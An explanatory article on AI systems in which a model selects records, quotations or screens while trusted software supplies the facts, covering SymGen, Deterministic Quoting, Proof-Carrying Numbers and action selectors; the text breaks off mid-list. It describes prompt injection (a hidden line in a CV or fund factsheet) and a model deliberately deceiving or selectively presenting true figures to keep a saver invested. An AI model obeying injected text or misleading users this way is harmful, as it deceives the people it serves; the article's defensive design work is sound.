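# AI systems in which the model chooses what to show and trusted software supplies the facts

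## What does it mean for a model to choose without writing the facts?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies now use these models to answer customers' questions about company records, such as an account, an order or a policy. A reply can be fluent but wrong, so some engineers divide the work. The model chooses which record or screen fits the question, and ordinary software fetches and displays the figures, quotations and statuses. The *trusted source* is the database, document store or service that the design treats as authoritative. The *renderer* is the ordinary software that turns the model's choices into what appears on the screen.

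In an invented example, a saver asks a pension app how one of its funds is doing. The fund returned 9% over the past year, -4% over three years and 2% over five. Its benchmark, the market index savers can compare it with, returned 14% over the past year. The fund charges an annual fee of 1.4%.

If the model writes the whole reply, the saver may read that the fund gained 11% last year and beat its benchmark. Both claims are false, and the app displays them unchecked. If the model instead writes a sentence with a gap, such as "The fund gained ___ over the past year, a strong result", the renderer fills the gap with 9% from the database. The figure is now right, but the model still chose the words "a strong result", which are unjustified because the fund trailed its benchmark by five points. In a third design, the model writes nothing that the saver reads. It issues a short command to open the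 app's one-year performance screen, and the saver sees a panel that the company's designers laid out, with "1-year return: +9%" under the fund's name. The model cannot change anything in that panel, but it did pick the most flattering of the fund's three returns.

Choosing what to show and writing the facts are separate powers. *Authorship* is the power to determine the exact text of a factual statement that the user reads. *Selection* is the power to choose which operation, record, passage or view the system uses, and in what order. A *view* is a prepared screen or component, such as a table or chart, that trusted software fills with data. A model that writes free text has both powers, but when it uses a prepared screen it has only selection.

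### Five levels of authorship

A model that writes free text can get any fact wrong, including a return, a date, a quotation, the name of the document it cites, or whether a transfer has gone through.

Many developers let the model write free text, then use software to compare each figure with the database and block any it cannot find. This would block the invented 11%, but "Your fund returned 14% last year" would pass, because the database lists 14% as the benchmark's return. A matching number doesn't reliably show which fact it came from. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, measured this on summaries of basketball games. They searched each summary for values in the match statistics and linked every hit to the field that held the value. Only 35% of the links were right in text by GPT-3.5 and 46% in text by GPT-4.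 A more sophisticated checker can also read the surrounding words, but it can misinterpret them. Words like "strong" have no database entry to check against.

In text with references, the model outputs an identifier in place of each value and the renderer looks the value up, so every figure on the screen matches the record it came from. The model still writes the sentence around the figure, and it can reference the wrong record. For example, if it writes "your fund returned" and then references the benchmark's field, the screen shows the benchmark's actual return, 14%, but falsely presents it as the fund's.

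With fixed templates, the company's writers compose the sentences in advance, and the model picks a template and the records that fill its slots. "A strong result" can appear only if somebody at the company wrote it. The model can still put the wrong fact in a sentence, and how much room it has to do so depends on how strictly the slots are defined. If a slot accepts any percentage, the model can present the benchmark's 14% as the fund's return. Limiting the slot to the fund's own returns prevents that error, but the model could still put the five-year figure into a sentence about the past year.

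When the model chooses whole views, each label comes with its value, so 14% can appear only under the word "benchmark". In the strictest version, which engineers call an action selector, the model only picks from a fixed list of operations. It can still open the wrong fund's page or answer a question about three years with the one-year panel. The facts on these screens are correct, but a hurried saver can mistake them for the answer. None of the five levels prevents errors that come from the database.

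### Three causes of the same false display

Suppose the saver reads that the fund beat its benchmark when it didn't. The model may have made a mistake, such as misreading a table or subtracting incorrectly. An outsider may have planted the claim. Or the model may have produced it on purpose, while its internal state encoded the true comparison.

The outsider's method is *prompt injection*, which means placing text in a model's input to change what the model does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that a language model enforces no boundary between its instructions and the material it is processing. A job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate, and the recruiter's software may act on it. In the pension app, the hidden line might be in a factsheet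 from a fund's marketing team. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate the weakness. In August 2026 the security foundation OWASP again ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* noted that the number of recorded incidents is still fairly low.

Telling a mistake from deliberate deception is harder, because the output can be the same word for word. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that assures a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible completion. It may have seen the negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged,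 that the user's false belief serves. They argue that a reader can't tell which explanation is right from the sentence alone, because the explanations differ in the process that produced it.

Researchers who try to measure deliberate falsehood therefore have to either give the model an intent to lie or infer one. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) gives the model a reason to lie, such as instructions to act as a salesperson who must make the sale no matter what, asks it questions whose answers it knows, and defines the rate of lying as 1 − P(truth | lying intent). *Telling FIBS* (2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them false, but acknowledges that it is generally difficult to say whether a model believes anything. The grading rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) doesn't count miscalculations or misreadings as deception, and counts withheld information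 only when the evidence suggests the model was trying to create or preserve a false impression.

A designer who restricts the model's output doesn't need to make this diagnosis, because all three causes have to act through the same last step, which puts characters on the screen. If the renderer takes no digits from the model, the saver never reads "11%", whether the model would have written it because it was confused, because a stranger told it to, or to keep the saver invested. David C similarly advises relying mainly on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

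Preventing the model from writing the facts probably protects better against mistakes than against an adversary, even when it removes the same false figures in both cases. The model still chooses what to show. A confused model may open the wrong view by accident, but a deceptive model, or one following an injected instruction, can look for the accurate view that best serves a particular aim.

### Lying, misleading and fabrication

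The most widely accepted definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. On this definition, nobody can lie by leaving something out, since an omission is not a statement. Deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief, which can be done without a false statement. In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such an answer a *palter*. *Misleading* is broader than deceiving because it includes causing a false belief unintentionally.

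Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, applied these distinctions to a graph of COVID-19 rates in the counties of Georgia. Each number matched its date and county, so the graph's maker perhaps told no lie, but its construction suggested a decline that the data did not show. Saul argues that if the maker had added in words that rates were steadily falling, that would certainly have been a lie. The graph corresponds to a view and the added sentence to free text. A model that can only open the pension app's one-year panel cannot add such a sentence, but it can still give the saver a similar false impression. This is *selective presentation*, which means showing true items chosen so that the whole gives a false impression.

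Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, reports that people dispute whether misleading is morally better than lying but agree that the two differ. Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, finds no conceptual, empirical or moral reason for the distinction. Whatever its moral standing, the distinction is useful in software design because a program can compare a displayed figure with a record but has no access to what the saver concluded.

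*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) presents an economic model in which the sender of a report has separate costs for lying and for deception. The lying cost grows with (r − s − x)², where r is the report, s is what the sender privately knows, and x is the distortion introduced by an imperfect language, so that s + x is the literally correct message. The deception cost grows with (P(r) − E(θ|s))², where P(r) is the receiver's belief about the true state θ after the report and E(θ|s) is the sender's own estimate of it. When trusted software supplies the facts, the lying term stays at or near zero, but the deception term can still be large, because the AI model's choice of what to show still affects what the reader believes. The law addresses both lying and deception. As Bertomeu and Cheynel point out, the US securities regulator can penalise a material misstatement without evidence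 that any investor relied on it, while consumer-protection law also covers omission and selective emphasis, even when no statement is false.

*Fabrication*, finally, means displaying a statement of fact that no source supplied, whether by mistake or on purpose. A model that guesses 9% has fabricated the figure even if the guess is right. If a renderer accurately copies a wrong database entry, the displayed statement is false but not fabricated. "Your fund returned 14%" is a fabrication even when a lookup supplied the number, if no record attributes that return to the fund. Shi and colleagues use the word slightly differently, for actively producing false content. They distinguish it from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", their term for technically true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. Of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed, all tested fabrication, nine tested omission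 and three touched on pragmatic distortion. Researchers have thus focused on the errors that are prevented by not letting the model write facts, and have rarely tested for omission and pragmatic distortion, which remain possible.

### Older forms of the idea

Computers wrote prose from databases long before language models. In 1983, Kukich's *Design of a Knowledge-Based Report Generator* described Ana, a program that turned a day's Dow Jones quotations into the opening paragraphs of a stock market report. A conventional program did the arithmetic, rules determined which messages the numbers supported, and a dictionary of 519 phrases drawn from journalists' reports supplied the wording. Even vague words had exact conditions; one rule let Ana call the market "mixed" if the Dow closed up while more stocks fell than rose. Ana could report Eastman Kodak's share price but not its announcement of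 a new colour film, because the database held no announcements.

Simpler systems inserted values into ready-made sentences, and both kinds are still used. van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, judge rules and templates the most reliable way to generate text that nobody will check, because these methods do not hallucinate. They also caution that a system that selects content cannot provide "the whole truth". Ana selected content using rules written by programmers, but in the newer designs a model makes the selection.

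The idea of a display that untrusted software cannot imitate comes from computer security. A malicious program could once draw a fake login screen and collect passwords. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1980s criteria for secure computers, introduced the term "trusted path" for a channel that assures users they are dealing with the component they intended. Windows NT provided one with Ctrl-Alt-Del, a key combination that takes the user out of other programs and brings up the system's own login prompt.

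Both lines of work returned in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. To resist prompt injection, Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant in which the model with access to tools never reads incoming email. That model handles only a variable name, and ordinary software, which Willison calls the Controller, displays the content. When the user wants a summary, a second, quarantined model still writes it. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it was complex and made the assistant worse to use. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues revived the report generator's approach. They distinguished their method from Kukich's generation of systems by having the language model write a new template for each reply.

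### What a chatbot's wording cost Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the matter to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

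Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot, and that customers did not have to double-check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights that should have cost 979.48. Rivers awarded the difference of 650.88 as damages for negligent misrepresentation, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02.

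The ruling does not show that a language model hallucinated, though commentators often cite the case as an example. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place more than two weeks before ChatGPT's release. *A Word of Caution*, a note by the law firm McMillan, also finds it unclear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence at all. The case does show the risk of letting a component state company policy when nobody has ensured that its wording matches the policy.

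The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to Air Canada's own page on bereavement travel, which correctly ruled out claims after the journey. A chatbot that could only open that page would have shown Moffatt the right rule. An airline using such a chatbot could still be liable, however, because the standard that Rivers applied requires a company to take reasonable care that its representations are accurate "and not misleading", and an accurate page can mislead a customer if it is badly chosen.

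## How can a reply contain figures and quotations the model did not write?

A model can write ordinary sentences and leave the facts to other software by putting a *reference*, an identifier for the renderer to look up, wherever a fact belongs. Developers have built several versions of this for figures and for quotations. They differ in what the renderer fails to catch in the model's output and in what the user sees when a lookup fails.

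### One figure, from the database to the screen

In the invented pension app, the saver asks how the fund did last year. Ordinary software retrieves the fund's record and gives every field an identifier:

```
fund.return_1y         9     percent
fund.return_3y        -4     percent
fund.return_5y         2     percent
fund.annual_fee        1.4   percent
benchmark.return_1y   14     percent
```

The model receives this list and writes a reply with an identifier where the figure should go:

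```
The fund gained {{fund.return_1y}} over the past year.
```

The renderer searches the reply for double braces, finds `fund.return_1y`, looks it up in the record and gets 9. It adds the percent sign and puts the result into the sentence, so the saver reads "The fund gained 9% over the past year." The saver would read the same sentence even if the model had produced a figure of 11% in its own reasoning.

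The lookup can fail, since the model might write `{{fund.return_2y}}` when the record has no two-year return. A renderer that *fails closed* shows nothing, or a plain warning, instead of a guess. The developer still has to decide how much to withhold. Deleting only the figure would leave "The fund gained over the past two years", which no record supports, so it is safer to drop the whole sentence.

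A model that can see the values can also type them. If it writes "The fund gained 11%" without braces, there is nothing to look up, and a renderer that only fills in references passes the sentence through. The renderer therefore also has to reject digits outside references, and even that rule misses "eleven per cent" and "nearly doubled". The developer could show the model only the field names, but then the model would have no information about whether the fund rose or fell. Its answer to a question about the past three years might come out as "The fund gained -4%".

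The renderer can handle some of the grammar. In *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026), a language model writes German medical notes around placeholders, and the renderer inflects whatever it inserts, so the surname Fehling becomes Fehlings in the genitive. The renderer also records where each insertion starts and ends, so the characters it supplied can be identified exactly. A pension app's renderer could similarly choose between "gained 9%" and "lost 4%" from the sign of the return, and highlight the characters that came from the database.

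### Limiting the model to identifiers that exist

The simplest protection against invented identifiers is to check them after the model has finished. Software on the company's server compares each identifier with the list for this reply and rejects any that isn't on it.

*Constrained decoding* acts earlier, while the model is still writing. At each step, the model computes a probability p(t) for every token t, or small piece of text, that could come next. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. If A is the set of permitted tokens, each token t in A gets the new probability

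q(t) = p(t) / Σ p(a), summed over all a in A.

The open-source library citeformer uses this method for citations. When a developer supplies N sources, the library builds a grammar in which a citation marker can contain only a number from 1 to N, and the decoder blocks any token that would break this rule. In the library's strictest mode, the model can't end a sentence without a citation. It also caps the text before each citation, at 240 characters by default, because small models could otherwise keep writing without ever finishing the sentence. Ordinary code writes the bibliography. The maintainers warn that none of this makes the source itself correct.

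Developers who use a commercial model can often get the same effect through the provider. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* uses constrained decoding to guarantee that a response fits a format the developer specifies. The developer can list the permitted identifiers in that format.

Constrained decoding can replace an invented identifier with a valid but wrong one. Suppose the saver asks about the past two years and each identifier is a single token. The model gives a probability of 50% to `fund.return_2y`, which doesn't exist, 30% to `fund.return_1y` and 20% to `fund.return_3y`. Constrained decoding removes the first option and rescales the others to 60% and 40%. The saver then gets a real figure for the wrong period, perhaps in a sentence that calls it the two-year return. A server-side check after decoding would have caught the invented identifier and shown a warning. A grammar should therefore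 include an identifier that means "no such record", so that the model has a valid way to decline.

### Claims with nowhere to put a number

John Wilger, a software developer, helped build an assistant that answered questions about a company's data. It occasionally reported a number that no tool had returned, usually because the model had done its own arithmetic and got it wrong. The team added an instruction to the prompt not to invent numbers, then added another after each new failure. This part of the prompt eventually reached a couple of hundred words, and the team had an automated test that checked only that those words were still there.

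Wilger's solution was to change the format in which the model states a number. The model may emit only two kinds of claim. A `Cite` names a call to a tool, such as a database query, and the field to read from its result. A `Compute` names a formula from a fixed list and the cited fields to run it on. Neither type has a slot for a value. To tell the saver how far the fund trailed its benchmark, a model in the pension app would emit something like this:

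```
{ formula: "delta",
  inputs: [ { toolCallId: "call_1", field: "fund.return_1y" },
            { toolCallId: "call_1", field: "benchmark.return_1y" } ] }
```

The model chose the comparison, and the company's code reads 9 and 14 from the result of that call, subtracts 14 from 9, and displays a gap of -5 percentage points.

The model could still type "11%" into the `field` slot, since a field name is just a string, but the code never prints that string. It only uses it to look up a field, and no field has that name. If a claim names a missing field, an unknown formula or a tool call that didn't happen in the current turn, the software withholds the answer and tells the model in plain language what was wrong so that it can try again.

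Wilger acknowledges that the format does not prevent errors in the surrounding sentence, a citation to the wrong field, or a figure that was wrongly defined before it reached the model.

A fixed list of formulas limits what the assistant can calculate. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) offers a more flexible but much heavier alternative that uses the proof-checking language Lean. In one example, four tool calls return 17, 19, 2 and 0, and the answer is 34. The system issues that answer only after Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, confirms that 34 = (17 + 19) − (2 + 0). An auditor can recheck the saved proof later without rerunning the language model.

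### SymGen: letting the model write its own template

The most thorough test of references in prose is still SymGen, a 2023 method by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues that revived the approach of the old report generators. They gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 data with named fields and asked it to write text with references in double braces, as in the pension example. A parser then replaced each reference with its value. If one reference failed, the parser printed "undefined" in its place. If syntax errors in the model's output kept the parser from running, the reader saw "The text is not available."

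Two ways of getting text with references have been tried. In the direct version, the model writes the references as it goes. In the indirect version, it first writes an ordinary reply and then rewrites it with references, which takes about twice as many tokens. The indirect version was used only with GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 didn't follow the procedure reliably.

Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 summaries of basketball games, a hard case because each game comes with about 640 data fields. They made 9,068 judgments and agreed with one another 97.8% of the time. GPT-3.5 had chosen the field that fitted the context 99.77% of the time and GPT-4 99.52%. Searching the finished text for matching values reached only 35% and 46%, because the software had to infer from the text alone which fact the model was stating.

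The effect of references on text quality varied by task. For every task except arithmetic, the table gives the results when the researchers first showed the model a few worked examples. For arithmetic, it compares SymGen with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. BLEU measures how much a text's wording overlaps with that of a reference text, from 0 to 100.

| Task and model | Measure | Ordinary text | Direct references | Indirect references |
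|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional biographies, GPT-4 | BLEU | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
| Basketball summaries, GPT-4 | BLEU | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Scientists' obituaries, GPT-3.5 | Facts recovered exactly | 79.3% | 78.6% | not tried |
| Finance questions, GPT-4 | Acceptable answers | 87.5% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| Finance questions, GPT-3.5 | Acceptable answers | 90.6% | 68.8% | not tried |
| Hard arithmetic, GPT-4 | Correct answers | 64.0% | 75.0% | not tried |

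The obituary task tested whether a model would repeat what it remembered about a famous scientist when the supplied record had been altered. References made little difference to the overall score, partly because the texts with references omitted slightly more facts. When the model was given no worked examples, the share of included facts that matched the record rose from 80.4% to 84.1% with references.

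GPT-3.5 did much worse on the finance questions when it used the method, though there were only 32 of them, such as which of two companies had the larger market value. It often referred to the right numbers and then named the wrong one as the largest. The researchers suspect that the references made comparison harder, because a model that writes `MarketCapitalization` can't see the actual figure as it finishes the sentence. The indirect version avoids this by letting the model reason in ordinary text first. Both models are long out of date, and the method probably hurts current ones less here.

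Most of the failed references on the finance questions involved one field, `50DayMovingAverage`, which the models kept writing in a form the parser couldn't read. Constrained decoding would prevent most such errors, as the researchers suggest. Clear names also help. SymGen did not work well when a basketball statistic was identified by its position in a list, but improved when the identifier contained the player's name. Failures were rare. In the biography, basketball and obituary tests, at most 4% of texts in any setting contained a reference that didn't resolve.

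SymGen also lets the model put arithmetic inside the braces, for instance to add the scores from two quarters of a game. This weakens the guarantee, since `{{fund.return_1y + 2}}` would display the false 11% in the pension app. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found a real error of this kind, in which a model wrongly added one to the values it referred to. Wilger's format prevents this because its formulas accept only cited fields as inputs.

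The researchers built SymGen mainly to help people check text, and they tested whether it did so with 60 people recruited online. Each person read four basketball summaries beside the table of statistics and judged whether each summary matched the table. For two of the four, hovering over a number showed the field it came from. The researchers gave each summary a 50% chance of containing an error, which they made by replacing one reference with another whose value differed by no more than two.

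With the references visible, people took an average of 1.98 minutes to check, about 20% less than the 2.50 minutes they took without them. They were no more likely to find the errors, which is surprising because hovering over a planted error would have shown that the number belonged to a different field. They were more confident in their answers (4.63 out of 5, against 4.44), and 83% agreed that the references made the task easier. The study is evidence that references save checking time, but it gives no evidence that readers will catch the mistakes that get through.

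### Deterministic Quoting

Quotations raise the same problem as figures. A model that copies a passage from a medical guideline can change a word or a dose. In 2024, Matt Yeung of Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described a remedy called Deterministic Quoting. The model chooses which passage to quote, and a database supplies the text.

Yeung started from a common design called retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant passages to the model along with the user's question. He made six changes to it:

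1. The software that cuts documents into passages makes them about a paragraph long, with boundaries that make sense to a reader, because the screen will show each passage whole.
2. Each passage gets a unique reference string, such as the document's title and section number.
3. The search software puts that string at the head of each passage it hands to the model.
4. The prompt tells the model to support its claims with quotations in the same format, string included.
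5. After the model has finished, ordinary software finds each quotation, keeps only its reference string and throws away the words that the model wrote. It looks the string up and inserts the original passage. If the string doesn't exist, the quotation is invalid.
6. The screen shows the inserted passages in a blue box with a link to the source, and the model's own prose on a white background.

The fifth change guarantees that a misquoted dose never reaches the reader. The model still writes out the whole quotation, but the software discards the model's copy without comparing it with the original.

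Yeung compared the modified system with an ordinary one built on GPT-4, using a private dataset with N = 60:

| | Ordinary system | With Deterministic Quoting |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations in the blue box | no blue box | 0 |
| Hallucinations outside the blue box | 12% | 2% |
| Quotation or data was relevant | 90% | 92% |
| User's question was answered | 83% | 88% |

The zero follows from the design, so it needs no experiment. The other rows are weak evidence. In a sample of 60, relevance improved by about one case and the number of answered questions rose by about three. Hallucinations outside the box fell more, from roughly seven cases to one, but the design doesn't guarantee this because the model still writes the prose around the quotations. Yeung called the results preliminary and claimed only that the method doesn't appear to make answers worse. Willison (2024), in *Deterministic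 Quoting*, judged the method a useful improvement but noted that the model may still pick misleading quotes.

Models have become much better at copying since then. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about guidelines for heart disease, blood pressure and diabetes, and told them to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation that they copied themselves. Allowing for formatting differences and ellipses, every quotation by Claude Opus 5 matched its source, compared with 69% of those by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In *VetScore* (2026), which tested models on veterinary questions, 93% of the excerpts from Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the source exactly, but only 42% of those from Mistral Small 4 did. Most of the mismatches were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases.

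For the strongest models, then, substitution now corrects few accidental copying errors. It still matters for cheaper models, and for any model following an injected instruction to misquote, since accurate copying on ordinary questions is little evidence of accuracy in that case. Zhang and colleagues also found that an accurately copied quotation may not fully support its claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. Most of the rest had partial support. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%. When the researchers looked for better quotations in the passages Claude Opus 5 had already read, its share rose to 85.1%. The model had usually read the evidence it needed but quoted too little of it or the wrong part.

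In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) describe a system that answers questions about computational linguistics papers using only passages from those papers, with no prose written by the model. The model only has to choose the passages, but this proved difficult. They scored the chosen words against those that human experts had marked as relevant, using F1, which falls both when a system includes irrelevant words and when it misses relevant ones. A small model trained for the task scored 53.6 out of 100, and the best general-purpose language model tested scored 48.7.

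### Quotations extracted by the provider's software

Yeung's method takes some work to build, but Willison thinks a feature that Anthropic added to its Claude models handles the difficult parts. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the provider's software splits each supplied document into sentences, which are the smallest units the model can cite. Developers who want larger or smaller units can divide the documents themselves. The model outputs a citation in a compact internal format, and the software converts it into a location in the document and extracts the text there. The developer doesn't pay for the quotation as output because the model never writes it, whereas Yeung's model wrote every quotation in full and the software then deleted it.

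The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* guaranteed that every citation would point to a real place in the documents, but not that the model's answer would match the cited text. In Anthropic's example, the model writes "the grass is green" and the software attaches the source sentence, "The grass is green." If the model had written "the grass is blue", the software could have attached the same sentence. A developer who wants the source's own words must therefore display the extracted text and treat the model's version as commentary.

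Citations can also be missing. In May 2026, developers could not combine the feature with Anthropic's structured outputs, so they could not force the model to fill in a form and cite a source for every entry. By November, Anthropic recommended asking for one line per entry, then using software to check that each line has a value and at least one citation, because the service guarantees neither.

In April, citeformer's *ADR-013* (2026) noted that Anthropic's service returned the exact passage, while the other services and local models that the library supports returned only a source number. With only the number, a developer has to show the reader the whole document or find the relevant passage some other way.

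### Proof-Carrying Numbers: the model writes and the renderer checks

All the methods so far either keep the model's version of a fact off the screen or put the source's text beside it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), written for statistics at the World Bank, instead has the model write the number along with an identifier. The renderer then checks the number before marking it as verified.

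When the system retrieves data, it turns each value into a claim with seven parts:

⟨claim_id, indicator, entity, time, v\*, u, m⟩

Here v\* is the correct value, u is its unit and m holds other details, such as the version of the dataset. In the pension app, the claim for the one-year return would have an identifier such as c1, the indicator "return", the fund as its entity, the past year as its time, 9 as its value and per cent as its unit. The model would then write:

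```
The fund gained <claim id="c1">9</claim>% over the past year.
```

The renderer converts the model's number to the claim's unit, which gives a value v̂, and compares it with v\*. The developer or the data provider chooses a policy that determines what counts as a match:

- **Exact:** v̂ = v\*.
- **Rounded:** the two values are equal after rounding to d decimal places.
- **Alias:** v̂ · s = v\* for some approved scale s, so "361 thousand" can match 361,000.
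- **Tolerance:** v̂ lies within max(δ, ρ|v\*|) of v\*, where δ is a fixed margin and ρ a proportional one, and the model has used a qualifier such as "about". With δ = 1 and ρ = 0, "about 10%" would pass for the fund's 9%, but a plain "10%" would not.

The matching policy determines which figures get a warning. In Solatorio's demonstration, the World Bank's database gave the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model wrote 5.69%. The policy required an exact match, so the renderer attached a warning to a sensible figure. A policy of rounding to two decimal places would have accepted it. Rounding to whole numbers would also accept "6%", which may be too loose for an official statistic.

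Solatorio proves several properties of the system. *Soundness* means that whenever the renderer marks a number as verified, some retrieved claim matches it under the policy. *Fail-closed* behaviour means that the renderer doesn't mark a number that has no identifier, has an identifier that doesn't exist, or fails the comparison. *Completeness* means that the renderer always marks a number if the model attaches a real identifier and the number matches. Tightening the policy can remove marks but never add them.

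These proofs are short because each property follows almost directly from how the checker works. They guarantee less than a reader might assume, since soundness requires only that *some* claim match the number. The sample code is stricter and looks up the particular claim the model named, but it doesn't check what the sentence says about the number. "Your fund returned 14%" would earn a mark if 14% were the benchmark's return and the model attached the benchmark's identifier. Reference substitution has the same weakness.

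Another theorem shows that only the renderer's own check can make a number verified, so a model or an attacker can't change a number's status by writing a tick or the word "verified" in the text. However, the theorem doesn't ensure that readers can tell a forged tick from a real one, so the interface still has to strip such symbols from the model's text or make its own mark impossible to imitate there.

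The false 11% shows how Proof-Carrying Numbers differs from substitution. With substitution, the model refers to the fund's one-year return only by identifier, so the saver reads 9%, whatever figure the model would have written. With Proof-Carrying Numbers, if the model writes "11" and attaches the right identifier, the number fails the check and the saver reads 11% with a warning beside it. If the model writes "11" with no identifier, which Solatorio calls a *bare* number, the renderer shows it without any mark, and the saver is supposed to take the missing mark as a sign of uncertainty. The system fails closed in that it withholds the mark, but the false number stays on the screen. A later section discusses whether people notice a missing mark.

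In exchange, the model can write more naturally. It can round a figure, say "about" or switch from millions to billions, as long as the checker's policy allows it. Developers can also add the system to an existing chatbot without rebuilding how it writes replies. A cautious developer could block every number that fails the check or lacks an identifier, which would protect against false figures almost as well as substitution does.

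The system's usefulness depends on how often the model attaches identifiers. If the model omits them, correct numbers appear without marks and the system looks unreliable. Solatorio reports that early experiments found "reasonable recall" but gives no figure. The system also can't yet verify a number the model has calculated, such as the fund's five-point gap to its benchmark, unless the database supplies that number as a separate claim. Solatorio suggests that future work check such numbers by running fixed functions over the retrieved claims, much as Wilger's `Compute` does.

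The World Bank has since turned the proposal into working software. Its *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* provides open-source packages for two programming languages, and its *The problem PCN addresses* explains how developers can connect them to their own data. The bank also uses the system in Data360 Chat, a chatbot that answers questions such as how GDP per person has changed in Kenya and Tanzania since 2010. The bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* describes a scheme in which a number the model never tagged appears without a mark. Its *Data AI Chatbot* instead describes two badges, "verified" for a number that came from a tool result and "unverified" for one that the model supplied without such a result, so readers of Data360 Chat have less need to notice a missing mark.

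## How can a model run whole screens and actions without supplying their text?

With references and quotations, the model still writes the sentences around each fact. It can also just pick an operation and write nothing the user reads. The company's software then carries out the operation and shows the result in words staff wrote in advance. Actions such as cancelling an order can work the same way, but they need two more screens, one where the user approves the action and one that reports what happened.

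### The action selector

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an assistant that resists prompt injection. The simplest is the action selector. The developer writes a fixed list of operations, and the model translates each request into one or more of them. In one example, a customer service chatbot can fetch a link to the customer's last order, open the password settings, or open the payment settings.

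The pension app's list might look like this:

```
show_performance_1y
show_performance_3y
show_performance_5y
show_fees
contact_support
none_of_these
```

When the saver asks how the fund did last year, the model outputs `show_performance_1y`. The software checks that this is on the list and opens the panel. If the model outputs something that isn't on the list, the app ignores it and shows its ordinary menu.

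The results of an operation never go back to the model, so a prompt injection hidden in a fund's factsheet can't influence it. The model still has to read the saver's own message, which might include text pasted from a malicious website. The worst that text can do is make the model pick the wrong item from the list, so every operation on the list should be safe to run by accident.

For a furniture shop's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a version in which no model generates anything. Software converts the customer's message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for each request on an approved list. It then measures how closely two embeddings a and b point in the same direction:

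similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

If the message is similar enough to an approved request, the software runs that request. It refuses harmless requests that nobody anticipated. It would probably confuse "over one year" with "over three years" more often than a language model would, since questions about the two periods have almost the same wording.

### Letting the model fill in parameters

A separate operation for every fund and period would make the list very long. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore also allow templates, such as a prepared database query with blanks for the model to fill. The pension app could replace its three performance operations with one:

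```
show_performance(fund, period)
```

The software checks both parameters before it runs anything. The period must be one, three or five years, and the fund must belong to the saver. The software takes the saver's identity from the login, never from the model.

These two slots can hold only a choice from a list. A free-text slot would let the model write its own text again. If the operation also accepted a `title`, the model could put "Beat its benchmark" above a panel of correct figures. A length limit wouldn't prevent this, and short text can carry instructions too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* suggests limiting the names of software functions to 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title, points out that an attacker could still use a name like `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which hints at a command that deletes files.

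A parameter can be valid and still not be what the user asked for. Alviano, Capalbo and colleagues, in *Embedding Safe AI Assistants into Web Apps with LLMASP*, presented in June 2026, try to catch this. Their assistant works on an existing product dashboard. In their example, a user types "Find me blue cashmere coats under €1500 for a business meeting", and the model turns this into filters for category, material, colour and price. Software then checks the filters in three stages:

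1. It rejects output with the wrong syntax.
2. It compares each value with the options and ranges on the dashboard, and corrects small differences such as "blue" for "BLUE".
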